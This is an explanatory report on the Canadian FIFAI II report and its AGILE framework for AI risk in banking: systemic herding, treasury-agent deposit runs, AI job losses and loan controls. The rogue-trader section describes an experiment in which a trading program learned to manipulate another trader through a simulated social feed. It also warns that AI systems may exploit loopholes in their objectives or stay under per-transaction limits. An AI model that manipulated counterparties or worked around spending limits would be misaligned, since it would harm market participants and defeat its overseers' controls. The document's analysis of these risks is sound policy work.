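# The AGILE framework for managing AI risk in Canadian finance

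## The report, its sponsors and its workshops

Canadian banks and insurers use artificial intelligence to catch fraud, decide on loans, price insurance and answer customers, and criminals use it against them. On 23 March 2026, the federal supervisor of these firms, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), and the non-profit Global Risk Institute in Financial Services (GRI) published *FIFAI II*, a report with advice on handling both uses. It is named after the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI), a series of workshops that the two bodies started in 2022 and resumed in 2025. The report's advice falls under five headings whose initials spell AGILE: Awareness, Guardrails, Innovation, Learning and Ecosystem Resiliency.

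The law firm Fasken gives the exact publication date in its bulletin *Adopting AI in Financial Services* (2026). The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) was already directing readers to the text on 25 March, in its *Final report from the second Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so some accounts are wrong to date publication to April, when Fasken's bulletin appeared.

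### The sponsors

Six bodies put their names to the foreword. Five are federal, and they do quite different jobs.

OSFI supervises the soundness of financial firms, which is roughly their ability to pay what they owe. It says it oversees about 400 institutions, including every bank in Canada, and 1,200 pension plans. Since 2023 it has also had to assess whether institutions protect themselves against threats to their integrity and security, such as foreign interference, so it has a direct interest in intruders who use AI.

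According to its *Annual report 2024 to 2025*, FCAC checks that financial firms comply with federal consumer protection law and their own public commitments, and it works to improve Canadians' financial literacy. The Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC) is the country's financial intelligence unit. It analyses reports of suspicious transactions for signs of money laundering and terrorist financing. According to OSFI, it also makes sure that thousands of businesses follow the laws against both.

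The Bank of Canada, the central bank, sets interest rates and looks for weaknesses in the financial system as a whole. According to OSFI's *Financial Institutions Supervisory Committee*, the Department of Finance supports the Minister of Finance, who has authority over federal financial legislation, including the statutes that govern the other agencies. A workshop participant who asks for a new law is therefore asking this department, regardless of who is hosting.

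The Global Risk Institute (GRI), the sixth sponsor, is the only one outside government. It says it was founded in 2011. It runs training, events and research for its members, which are financial institutions, governments and regulators. It had 45 members in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance requires specific safeguards*, OSFI's press release for the first forum. Both the supervisors and the kind of firm they supervise therefore belong to the organisation that co-hosted every workshop. This makes GRI a natural convener, but it also means the result is not an outside audit.

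None of the sponsors is a provincial body, although provinces regulate securities trading and most credit unions, and the sponsors count 14 jurisdictions in Canadian financial regulation. Provincial officials attended the workshops.

### The first forum and the EDGE principles

In September 2020, OSFI published a discussion paper on whether AI models in finance were sound and explainable, and who was accountable for them. Surveys and closer studies of selected institutions followed. In 2022, OSFI and GRI held the first forum (FIFAI I), inviting people from banks, insurers, pension plans, technology firms, universities and government. At the first of its four workshops, participants chose the subjects they thought most important, which became the EDGE principles of Explainability, Data, Governance and Ethics. OSFI's *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented the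 principles in April of that year.

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Participants agreed that the right degree depends on who needs the explanation, how complex the model is and how important the decision is. A model for granting credit, for example, should be more explainable than a marketing chatbot. They disagreed about whether to use opaque models that may perform better. Some preferred to use models simple enough to understand directly and invest in better data. Others would accept an opaque model if a second, simpler model could explain its outputs afterwards. The 2023 report acknowledges that such explanations can be misleading. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine and Harvard designed biased models whose bias did not show up in explanations from two popular tools, LIME and SHAP.

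The data principle is that data should be accurate, consistent and complete, which is hard to achieve when an institution keeps its records in separate silos or buys them from outside. Governance means clear responsibilities and a defined appetite for risk. Participants warned that it can become form-filling, where staff complete every element of a prescribed framework and stop thinking about the risk. Much of the forum's work on ethics concerned fairness. Institutions commonly keep certain personal attributes out of their models, and may not collect them at all. The models' results may still differ between groups, and this is difficult to test without data on those attributes.

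All four EDGE principles concern AI that an institution builds, buys or runs. By 2025 the sponsors thought this too narrow, because institutions had adopted AI rapidly, the technology had advanced, and AI was increasingly changing the world outside the institution. The third reason is the most important. A bank can explain every credit decision, keep its data in order and satisfy its ethics committee, but a caller with a cloned voice can still persuade its help desk to reset a password. EDGE also offers little to a lender whose borrowers lose their jobs to automation.

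The sponsors call EDGE the foundation for responsible adoption and place AGILE on top of it. Participants believed that Canadian institutions had generally aligned with EDGE, and the sponsors support this with a 2025 ranking by Evident Insights, a firm that benchmarks AI use in banking and insurance. It placed Canada's five largest banks and two Canadian insurers in the global top 15 for "transparency of responsible AI activities". This support is limited because the ranking measures how open large firms are about their responsible AI work, not whether their controls work, and it leaves out the several hundred smaller institutions.

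The report's glossary defines generative AI as AI that produces content such as text, images or code from patterns it has learned in training data. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The sponsors define agentic AI in two ways. The glossary's definition, "AI systems capable of autonomously initiating actions or decisions", would, taken literally, include a decades-old program that blocks a suspicious card payment. OSFI's *FIFAI II* interim report on financial stability is more exact. It distinguishes agentic AI by its increasing ability to pursue goals on its own by making decisions in several steps, using tools and carrying out tasks. A system that drafts a memo about where a company should keep its cash is generative, while one that watches interest rates and moves the cash itself is agentic. The concerns raised about agents in the workshops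 are about this second kind of system. Frontier AI, which the glossary does not define, means the most capable general AI models available at a given time. The models it refers to therefore change from year to year, and the report notes that language models that seemed revolutionary in 2023 now count as primitive.

### Four workshops and their polls

The second forum (FIFAI II) held four workshops in 2025. OSFI's *FIFAI II* interim report on security describes the first. Global Risk Institute's *FIFAI II* on financial crime gives the hosts and attendance for the second, and Global Risk Institute's *FIFAI II* on consumer protection gives them for the fourth.

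| Date (2025) | Hosts | Subject | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | OSFI, Department of Finance, GRI | Security and cybersecurity | 56 |
| 1 October | FINTRAC, GRI | Financial crime | More than 60 |
| 29 October | OSFI, Department of Finance, Bank of Canada, GRI | Financial stability | More than 50 |
| 13 November | FCAC, GRI | Financial well-being and consumer protection | More than 55 |

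The sponsors thank more than 170 participants. Attendance at the four workshops totalled at least 220, so a fair number of people went to more than one. Participants came from banks, insurers, asset managers, credit unions, technology companies, universities and government, and the consumer workshop also drew advocacy groups and law firms, according to FCAC's *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence workshop* (2025).

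At each workshop, speakers gave presentations, participants discussed them, and the organisers asked the participants multiple-choice questions. The hosts then wrote an interim report on each workshop, and the final report combines the four interim reports. Nobody tested a recommendation in a working institution or measured its results at any stage.

The percentages from these polls are imprecise because, with 50 or 60 people in a room, one person accounts for about two percentage points. The organisers published the percentages without the number of people who had answered. Not all 56 people at the security workshop can have answered, because 60% chose one obstacle and 56% another, and no whole number of people out of 56 rounds to either percentage. OSFI describes the second obstacle as following closely behind the first, but the difference is probably only two people.

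The organisers invited people for their expertise and position, not at random, so their answers cannot be used to estimate opinion across Canadian finance. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points on a result near 50%.

Participants at the stability workshop could choose two answers, and in two of the three published charts the shares add up to about 160%. In the third they add up to exactly 100%, even though it carries the same note that the total exceeds 100 because people could pick two. Participants may have had only one vote on that question, or the chart may show shares of votes while the others show shares of people. Either way, readers cannot safely compare 35% in the third chart with 52% in the first. Participants chose from a list on every question, so a concern missing from the list could not be the top answer.

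The polls show what well-placed people feared in 2025 and which remedies they favoured. Their views have some value because someone who runs a bank's security team sees attacks that never reach the newspapers. Investment Executive's *Market manipulation* reported that 89% of the financial crime workshop named fraud as the crime that AI was most likely to increase. That majority is so large that sampling problems could not plausibly have hidden a preference for money laundering among the participants. Large majorities on questions within the participants' own experience deserve the most weight.

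The answers to policy questions deserve less weight, because the published results do not show how each group voted. About half of the participants in the stability workshop supported legislation to regulate outside suppliers of AI. Such a law would help banks by imposing duties on suppliers they have little power to bargain with, while supervisors would have to enforce it.

The polls cannot show how often AI-enabled attacks succeed, what they cost, or whether a recommended control would stop them. The outside figures in the final report do not show this either. The report cites Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, for a twentyfold rise in deepfake attacks over three years, but that figure counts attempts and does not measure how many succeeded. The estimates from the bank Citi and the International Monetary Fund concern jobs exposed to automation. Earlier, in December 2023,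 OSFI and FCAC sent regulated institutions a voluntary questionnaire on AI and quantum computing, according to OSFI. Voluntary answers have their own bias, but a firm's description of its own systems is better evidence of current practice than a poll about the industry.

### A report without regulatory force

According to a disclaimer above the foreword, the content reflects the views of individual speakers and participants and should not be read as guidance. The disclaimer names the five federal sponsors and notes that their views may differ, as may those of "any other regulatory authorities, currently or in the future". An institution breaks no rule by ignoring AGILE. OSFI sets out its expectations of institutions in separate guidelines.

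The arrangement is a little odd, since the bodies in the disclaimer are also the hosts and signatories, and the head of OSFI, Peter Routledge, is quoted at the start of the executive summary. But it means that people from banks and agencies can speak freely without committing anyone, and regulators can publish criticism of their own rules without accepting it. Several recommendations are addressed to regulators, including a request that they clarify how existing rules apply to AI.

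The first forum's report carried much the same disclaimer, but OSFI and FCAC later described its EDGE principles as "a cornerstone for responsible AI use" when they reported on AI at federally regulated institutions. AGILE is not binding, but compliance officers may still face questions from supervisors that draw on it.

### AGILE in outline

The final report sorts the risks into six categories: strategic mistakes in adopting AI, security and cybersecurity threats, harm to consumers, gaps in knowledge and talent, dependence on a few outside suppliers, and threats to financial stability. The five headings of advice are these:

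- Awareness: boards and managers should keep track of how AI changes the risks they face, and include AI in their monitoring and stress tests, which are calculations of how an institution would hold up in a severe but plausible scenario.
- Guardrails: institutions should apply sound controls consistently, with good data, human oversight of high-impact decisions, openness towards customers and close checks on suppliers.
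- Innovation: institutions should treat AI as a source of growth and invest in the staff and systems to use it responsibly.
- Learning: everyone from directors to customers should know enough about AI to use it safely and recognise its misuse.
- Ecosystem Resiliency: institutions and public bodies should strengthen shared defences, including supplier oversight, digital identity, the exchange of threat information and crisis response.

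The categories and the headings do not match one to one. Advice about suppliers appears under both Guardrails and Ecosystem Resiliency, and advice about plain-language disclosure to customers appears under both Guardrails and Learning. The overlap on suppliers makes sense because a bank can examine its own contracts but cannot find out on its own how many other banks rely on the same cloud company.

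Each heading has one immediate priority and one for the "short to medium term". The immediate priorities are informing boards, getting basic cyber hygiene right, encouraging experiments, starting training and clarifying existing rules, most of which institutions and regulators can begin with their existing powers. The later priorities need more money or more agreement, and include stress tests with AI-driven economic scenarios, the replacement of old computer systems, training partnerships with universities, and a legal framework for sharing information about threats. The sponsors set no dates, budgets or measures of success for any of the ten priorities.

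## Awareness: preparing for AI shocks to markets, deposits and loans

Most of the advice under Awareness concerns losses that start outside an institution. Even if a bank's own AI works perfectly, the bank can lose money when other people's software sells shares, withdraws deposits or replaces its borrowers at work. AGILE's sponsors want boards and managers to add such events to their lists of emerging risks and estimate their cost.

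The thinking behind this comes largely from the October 2025 workshop on financial stability. OSFI and its co-hosts asked participants to choose up to two main sources of systemic risk from AI, meaning the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working properly. Of the participants, 44% chose autonomous AI that influences markets, 32% chose dependence on a few third parties, 30% chose feedback loops between AI systems, 28% chose AI-driven shocks to the real economy, and 22% chose reliance on AI with no "human in the loop".

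The gaps between 32%, 30% and 28% are about one person each, and the answers overlap. Someone who feared that trading agents would trigger each other's trades could reasonably have chosen the first, the third or the last. The poll supports the view that autonomous systems worried this group most, but it doesn't support a ranking of the other concerns.

### Trading models that sell together

Suppose several funds use models that learned from the same price histories and read the same news. A bad headline leads them all to sell within seconds of each other. The price drops, which other models treat as a reason to sell. Dealers who normally buy from sellers start losing money and buy less, so each new sale moves the price more. The price may end up far below what the headline justified.

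Workshop participants thought shares and exchange-traded derivatives were most exposed to this. They also worried about unregulated traders, who can adopt complex AI faster than banks and may have weaker controls.

AGILE's first safeguard is in-house models, trained on an institution's own data, which are meant to keep institutions from all reaching the same conclusion. Early-warning indicators, such as order flow and the gap between buying and selling prices, can show that dealers are withdrawing from the market. Circuit breakers then pause trading, kill switches shut down a particular system, and dynamic risk limits reduce the positions a firm may hold as conditions worsen. The sponsors also recommend stress tests in which market liquidity disappears and a bank calculates its losses assuming it cannot sell its holdings near the last quoted price.

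Some participants doubted that herding was much of a danger. According to OSFI, they saw volatility as a fundamental part of their business and thought existing controls and technical thresholds made system-wide herding less likely. Canadian institutions have also developed proprietary trading models that do not rely on third parties, which should make them less likely to trade the same way at the same time.

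That last argument depends on whether models from different makers behave differently. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven large language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared the remainders. These were correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company had no significant effect on the correlation.

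A short formula shows why this matters. Take N traders whose leftover behaviour has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because their quirks cancel out, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, the second term was about 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half the variance.

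This result has two limitations. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. All seven were also general-purpose language models, so the result is weak evidence about a bank that trains its own trading model from scratch on its own records. It is evidence against a bank's claim that its system is proprietary if the bank built it by adding private data and instructions to a commercial model.

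Acting alike can also be harmless. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. They then gave every model eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, worse than chance.

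The test was harsh, because all the traders received the same false comments in every round, and small, with only three runs per condition. The models were also well behind the best available by late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool. AGILE's sponsors list market volatility and disinformation campaigns as separate entries for a risk inventory. The experiment suggests that an institution should probably combine them in a stress test, because the similarity between the models was helpful until false information reached all of them at once and made it dangerous.

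AI agents that ignore the crowd will still move with it if they all have the same information and interpret it in the same way. The earlier finding is therefore compatible with Federal Reserve experiments that seem at first to favour the doubters. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that AI agents in those experiments herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. In the experiments behind *Machine Spirits* (2026), even markets that mixed different language models could swing widely without any outside shock.

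All of this evidence comes from laboratories. None of the studies in the *AI Agent Observability in Finance* survey measures herding among agents in live trading or records how agents at different firms affect each other in a real market. Such trading may still be rare. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The doubters at the workshop were therefore probably right about the markets of 2025, but their case for the next few years is weaker because it relies on controls that nobody has tried against large numbers of trading agents.

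It also rests on controls that some markets lack. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), the economist Tobias Adrian warned that AI could bring fast automated trading to less frequently traded assets outside exchanges, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. Even where the controls exist, agents might make decisions too fast for the usual process of alerting a manager and pulling a kill switch, a problem that members discussed in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Breeden raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. AGILE mainly advises individual institutions, whose own kill switches can't stop their competitors from selling.

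Central banks have begun to build better tests. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are putting AI portfolio managers into a simulated market to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether this amplifies stress, and which interventions help. The project was still under way in June 2026. The Financial Stability Board told the G20 in October 2025 that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking these risks, according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025).

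### The AI agent as rogue trader

Workshop participants compared an AI agent to a rogue trader, an employee who places bets the bank never authorised, and suggested similar controls. Banks guard against rogue trading by limiting the size of traders' positions and having other staff confirm and record the trades. Both measures suit software well; a hard limit on an agent's spending, for example, works regardless of how the agent reasons.

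The comparison is less useful on intent, because a rogue trader generally knows that the trades are forbidden. A keynote speaker at the workshop warned that AI systems may exploit loopholes in the objectives people set for them, and that relying on current rules about intent would not be responsible. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which researchers let a trading program control a language model that posted on a simulated social media feed. The program learned to manipulate another trader that followed the mood of the feed, and raised its own profit by about 50%. It would be hard to prove that the program meant to deceive.

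AGILE would require human approval for high-impact actions and set out in advance where agents may operate alone. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person check everything an agent does. The two positions are compatible, but the sponsors do not define "high-impact", and an agent can easily stay below a per-transaction limit. An agent allowed to send $1 million at a time without approval could send $500 million in 500 payments, so the limit has to cover the running total as well.

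The workshop also recommended that when one agent supervises another, the two should run on different underlying models. This is sensible, but Ross and colleagues found correlations between different companies' models, which suggests that the supervisor may be less independent than it looks. They measured trading decisions, not the ability to catch another model's mistakes, so the size of the problem is unknown. The supervisor's independence matters because, as participants pointed out, errors compound when several agents work on one task, and retracing how the agents reached a decision is virtually impossible. An institution may therefore have to stop a faulty system without knowing what went wrong.

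### Treasury agents and the 30-day rule

Companies keep cash in banks to pay wages and suppliers. Many keep more there than they need because moving small sums around all day is not worth a treasurer's time. A treasury agent of the kind described in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) can sweep up idle balances and respond to triggers around the clock. If someone manipulates or misconfigures it, it can also move the company's money quickly.

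According to OSFI, workshop participants feared that such agents could make corporate deposits less stable by responding more actively to news, social media rumours and posted interest rates. For example, a false report that a bank is in trouble might start a run. Agents at hundreds of companies might withdraw their cash, since moving it costs almost nothing and leaving it could mean losing it. The bank would sell assets to cover the withdrawals, and as news of them spread, the remaining depositors would have a stronger reason to leave than the first ones had.

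Canadian banks already have to prepare for runs. Under OSFI's *Liquidity Adequacy Requirements (LAR)*, whose current version took effect on 1 May 2026, a bank must normally hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover its net outflows over 30 days of stress. The bank estimates outflows by multiplying each type of deposit by a run-off rate, the share that OSFI assumes will leave in that time. The rate is 40% for ordinary corporate deposits, or 20% if insurance covers the full amount. It is 25% for "operational" deposits, which a company needs for things like payroll and payments, and 100% for most deposits from other financial firms. The changes listed in OSFI's *Backgrounder* on the draft 2027 version concern other parts of the guideline, such as which assets count as liquid.

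In this invented example, a bank has $10 billion in ordinary corporate deposits that insurance does not fully cover, and no other cash flows. At 40%, the assumed outflow is $4 billion over 30 days, or about $133 million a day if it leaves evenly. The bank holds exactly $4 billion in liquid assets, so it meets the requirement. Then a rumour prompts the agents to withdraw money, while all other depositors leave theirs in the bank.

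| Share of deposits that agents control | Share of those deposits they move | Withdrawn in one day | Liquid assets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 40% | 100% | $4 billion | None |
| 60% | 75% | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion short |

The bank runs out of liquid assets when the first percentage multiplied by the second exceeds 40%. Even in the mildest case, it pays out 15 days' worth of the assumed outflow in a single day. That total is well within what the rule allows for, but the pace is faster. OSFI expects a bank to be able to turn its liquid assets into cash at any time during the 30 days, but allows for each asset's normal settlement period. It also warns that the scenario does not cover needs that arise within a day. A bank could therefore own enough bonds and still run short of cash during the day.

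Runs this fast have already happened without AI agents. In March 2023, depositors asked Silicon Valley Bank for more than $40 billion in one day (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). Agents would also work through the night, and they could all react to the same report before any treasurer had read it.

Fu and colleagues also simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all played by the same language model, who decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank would survive if enough of them stayed. Nobody told the depositors to cause trouble, but the bank failed in 77% of the runs, and with four of the seven models tested it failed every time. When depositors could form coalitions whose members bound themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%.

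The researchers designed the bank so that its survival depended on what depositors did, and in the basic version the agents could not communicate. The 77% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. The drop to 26% is more informative because only the arrangements between depositors changed. Commitments worked when many depositors made them early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

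AGILE's final report describes how treasury agents could speed up withdrawals, but none of its recommendations under Awareness is specifically about deposits. The controls it proposes for agents do not fit the problem well either, because an institution can put a kill switch only on its own systems, and these agents belong to its customers. A bank that refused their withdrawals would also seem to confirm any rumour that it was in trouble.

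A bank has some influence over the terms of its deposits. Under OSFI's rules, corporate funding does not count as an outflow if the customer must give more than 30 days' notice to withdraw it. A bank could pay companies a higher rate to accept such notice periods, which would be a real-world version of the commitments in the experiment, but it would have to make the offer while times were good.

Agents could also make some operational deposits ineligible for the 25% rate. A deposit qualifies only if the customer relies on the bank for payments or similar services and must either give at least 30 days' notice or face significant switching costs. OSFI says a customer with adequate back-up arrangements would not meet the reliance test. A company whose agent can reroute its payroll through a second bank overnight would probably fail it. If a bank had to reclassify $1 billion of these deposits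 from 25% to 40%, it would need another $150 million in liquid assets. Supervisors could ask banks to check for such customers now, without a new rule.

### Job losses and the K-shaped economy

The third danger develops over months or years. Companies replace workers with AI, or lose customers to competitors that use it better, and some of those workers and companies then cannot repay their loans. Some workshop participants thought this was the main way AI could cause a systemically significant shock.

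Lenders estimate the cost with a standard formula:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying, usually within a year. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover, and exposure is the amount owed. For $10 billion in loans with a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss given default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $10 billion, or $80 million.

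Participants expected the effects to be uneven. In a "K-shaped" economy, some people and companies prosper while others decline, like the two arms of the letter. The next example, which also uses invented numbers, assumes a bank has lent $10 billion to each group.

| | Borrowers who prosper | Borrowers who decline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Falls from 2% to 1% | Rises from 2% to 5% |
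| Loss given default | Stays at 40% | Rises from 40% to 50% |
| Expected loss | Falls from $80 million to $40 million | Rises from $80 million to $250 million |

The bank's total expected loss rises from $160 million to $290 million, even though half its borrowers are better off. A lender gains little when a borrower prospers, because the borrower still owes only the agreed interest and the probability of default cannot fall below zero. The bank could save at most $80 million on the first group, but it could lose many times that on the second.

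Using averages across both groups would understate the expected loss. The average probability of default is now 3% and the average loss given default is 45%, which would give an expected loss of $270 million on the $20 billion. The true figure is $20 million higher because the borrowers most likely to default are also the ones from whom the bank recovers least. This can easily happen when a town loses its main employer, because people lose their jobs and the homes securing their mortgages fall in value. The sponsors are therefore right to advise stress tests with uneven outcomes across industries and regions.

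It is much harder to say how severe those scenarios should be, and the job figures in the final report are not enough to decide it. OSFI and its co-sponsors cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund estimate that AI automation will affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and a 2024 Citi prediction that 54% of finance jobs face potential displacement. A job can be "affected" because AI makes the person doing it more productive, and "potential" displacement may never happen. The Citi figure also covers only finance, which employs a small part of any bank's borrowers.

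To estimate defaults from exposure to AI, a lender also needs to know how many of the affected borrowers will lose their jobs, how quickly, and how many of those will default. Suppose, for illustration, that AI affects the jobs of 60% of borrowers, that 5% of those borrowers lose their jobs in a year, and that 20% of the people who lose their jobs default. This adds 0.6 percentage points to the probability of default. If 20% of the affected borrowers lose their jobs instead, it adds 2.4 points. The result depends heavily on the number and speed of job losses, and the sponsors estimate neither. Institutions would do better to test a range of job losses than to treat 60% or 54% as a forecast.

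Any such losses would come on top of existing strains. In its risk outlook for 2026–27, OSFI reported a softer labour market and rising mortgage delinquencies, and said 52% of Canadian mortgages would come up for renewal by the end of 2027. It did not expect losses on loans secured by real estate to affect capital materially at the vast majority of lenders, because they have strong earnings and have already set money aside for bad loans. It listed trade negotiations and volatile commodity prices among the pressures on the housing market, but not job losses from AI.

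Participants wanted government and industry to share data that would link job losses to credit risk, and they suggested incentives for institutions to redeploy staff instead of dismissing them. They also thought lenders might need to recalibrate their credit models if job losses mounted. Recalibration may be especially important for lenders that use AI to approve loans. Adrian pointed out that models that work well in normal times may behave differently when defaults rise, and that a credit downturn will be the real test of AI-driven lending. A model trained on years when office workers rarely defaulted could keep approving their loans well into a wave of layoffs.

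### What boards should watch

The sponsors ask directors and senior managers to learn enough about AI to understand its abilities, limits and risks, and to appoint an executive to oversee it if nobody does yet. This takes few resources. Directors do not need to know how a language model works to ask how much cash corporate clients could withdraw in a single morning, or which holdings the bank could not sell in a crisis.

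Boards also do not need to treat AI as a separate risk. OSFI's top three risks for 2026–27 are mortgage and other real estate lending, non-bank financial firms such as hedge funds, and funding and liquidity. AI is on a longer list of other concerns. But job losses from AI would show up in mortgage defaults, synchronised selling could force hedge funds to unwind positions that banks have financed, and AI treasury agents would cause a liquidity problem. Many boards already review stress tests on these subjects. Adding AI to those tests as a cause, with a faster timetable and more events happening at once, would be easier than building new ones.

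AGILE also calls for "triggers" that would make an institution revisit its governance as technologies such as agentic AI and quantum computing move "from concept to reality". The sponsors give no examples. A useful trigger would be a measurable event that the institution has named in advance. One might be the first time an agent on the trading desk places orders instead of doing research. Another might be when customers' agents control 20% of corporate deposits, although a bank would first need a way to identify those agents. For loans, it could be when unemployment in a major industry rises above the level assumed in the last stress test.

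An annual review may be too slow to catch such changes. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected risks from AI to increase, "potentially rapidly", as financial firms expanded their use of advanced systems (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The Asian Banker reported that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run on their own for hours, but that its chief analytics officer considered longer-running agents not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. A board could set a limit in its policy on how long agents may run on their own, and require a new review before any agent exceeds it.

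## Guardrails: controls inside institutions and protection for customers

The Guardrails advice covers AI that an institution runs itself and the customers affected by that AI. AGILE's sponsors recommend controls at every stage, from the data that enters a system to any complaints about its decisions.

A hypothetical loan refusal shows how these controls would work. Nadia asks her bank for $15,000 to buy a car. A model scores her banking history and credit report, and the bank lends to people who score at least 610. Nadia scores 580, partly because she has a high credit card balance and partly because the bank's records show irregular income. The card balance is correct, but the income record is wrong. She has a steady salary, but she changed jobs in the spring and her new employer pays her through a payroll company abroad. The bank categorizes transactions with an outside supplier's software,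 which labelled her pay as transfers from a private individual. A loan officer sees the score, agrees with it and refuses the loan.

### Inclusion by design

Much of the advice on customers reflects the November 2025 workshop on consumer protection. According to the Global Risk Institute, participants identified three principles: inclusion by design, AI literacy, and "innovation and resilience". The third is that an innovative and resilient financial sector generally benefits consumers. That may well be true, but it is a belief about the industry, so customers could not hold their banks to it.

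Inclusion by design requires more of a bank, but how much more depends on the definition. Under the workshop's definition, institutions should consider consumers' interests from the outset when they develop AI tools. The final report's glossary defines it as deliberately creating systems that "ensure equitable access and outcomes for diverse populations". A bank could meet the first definition by inviting a consumer group to its design meetings, but to meet the second it would have to check who actually gets loans. The second is more useful because lending data can show whether a bank has met it.

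The sponsors say AI could leave some groups worse off, including people with low incomes, newcomers to Canada, Indigenous communities, older people and people with disabilities. A designer who considers newcomers, for example, might ask how their software will handle pay from abroad.

### Data, documentation and testing

AGILE's sponsors want data to be accurate, accessible and fit for purpose, including data from outside suppliers. According to OSFI, institutions called data-related risks a "top concern" in a 2024 report on their use of AI.

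Nadia's data would pass many accuracy checks because the amount, date and account number of every deposit are correct, and only the label is wrong. To find the mistake, the bank needs data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and how it was changed. An employee could then trace the "irregular income" flag back to the supplier's label, and from there to the deposits. Without that record, the employee could mistake the flag for a fact about Nadia. Even with it, the bank may be unable to find out why the deposits were mislabelled if it never obtained the right to see how the supplier's software assigns labels.

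The sponsors also ask for clear documentation of AI processes, which OSFI's Guideline E-23 on model risk covers in more detail. Good documentation would include a model's known weaknesses. The bank's developers may have written down that the income flag is unreliable for people who recently changed jobs, but this helps Nadia only if the loan officer sees the warning. The Canadian fintech association NCFA argues in *OSFI and GRI Workshops Reveal What Regulated AI Needs* (2026) that governance of lending and similar uses has to show up in controls and evidence. A warning on the loan officer's screen would meet that standard better than a paragraph in a policy manual.

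Testing should catch errors that the developers did not foresee. A lender usually compares the defaults its model predicted with the defaults that occurred. This works well for the loans it made, but provides no direct evidence about the applicants it refused. Suppose a lender approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 140 of those borrowers default. It can check that 2% default rate against the model's forecast, but the result would be the same whether 600 or 2,400 of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid.

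A bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of people just below the pass mark, although some of them would default. It would be cheaper to have auditors check the inputs in a sample of refused applications against the original records, and they might find Nadia's that way. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Lee (2025) called for consistent audits of AI outputs and for fair and accurate training data, and gave loan denials as an example of a high-impact use.

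### Hidden proxies for protected traits

Federal human rights law forbids banks from discriminating on grounds such as national or ethnic origin, so Nadia's bank keeps applicants' origins out of its model. The model may still treat people differently by origin if it uses a proxy, which is other data that tends to go with the trait.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 applicants are immigrants. The bank's staff never enter an applicant's country of birth, but its software infers from transactions who regularly supports relatives abroad. It picks out 140 of the immigrants and 40 of the other 800 applicants. If the model marks them all down far enough to refuse them, the bank turns away 70% of immigrants and 5% of everyone else on this ground alone.

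A paper on the website of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes aggregated and inferred data as riskier than almost any type of personal information that people share. One reason is that people can't decline to share information that is inferred without their knowledge. Removing a single proxy may not help much, since a model can often reconstruct the same pattern from international phone bills, shops and postal codes.

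The difference between 70% and 5% is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to determine whether the model is unfair. The bank would next compare applicants with similar incomes and debts. If those who support relatives abroad default no more often than the others, the inference does not help predict risk and is mostly a proxy for origin. If they default more often, the bank has to decide whether a somewhat better forecast justifies the effect on immigrants. AGILE's sponsors ask for fair systems but offer no rule for making that choice.

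Either comparison requires data on applicants' origin, which participants in the first forum pointed out the bank may not hold. The bank could ask applicants to volunteer this information after it has decided on their applications, and store the answers where neither the model nor the loan officers can use them.

### The loan officer's review

The sponsors recommend human oversight of "material decisions", and refusing a car loan should count as one. A reviewer is there to notice circumstances the model handles badly, such as a new job with unusual payroll arrangements.

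Nadia's loan officer had little chance of noticing, because the screen showed a score and two reasons but not the deposits behind them. In many workplaces, agreeing with a system is also easier than overruling it, because only overruling requires a written justification.

A bank can't judge its reviewers by counting how often they overrule the model. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers reverse 30% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the correct ones. They would overrule the model 34 times, and 19 of those reversals would be mistakes.

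| | Reversed | Left in place |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong refusals | 15 | 35 |
| 950 right refusals | 19 | 931 |

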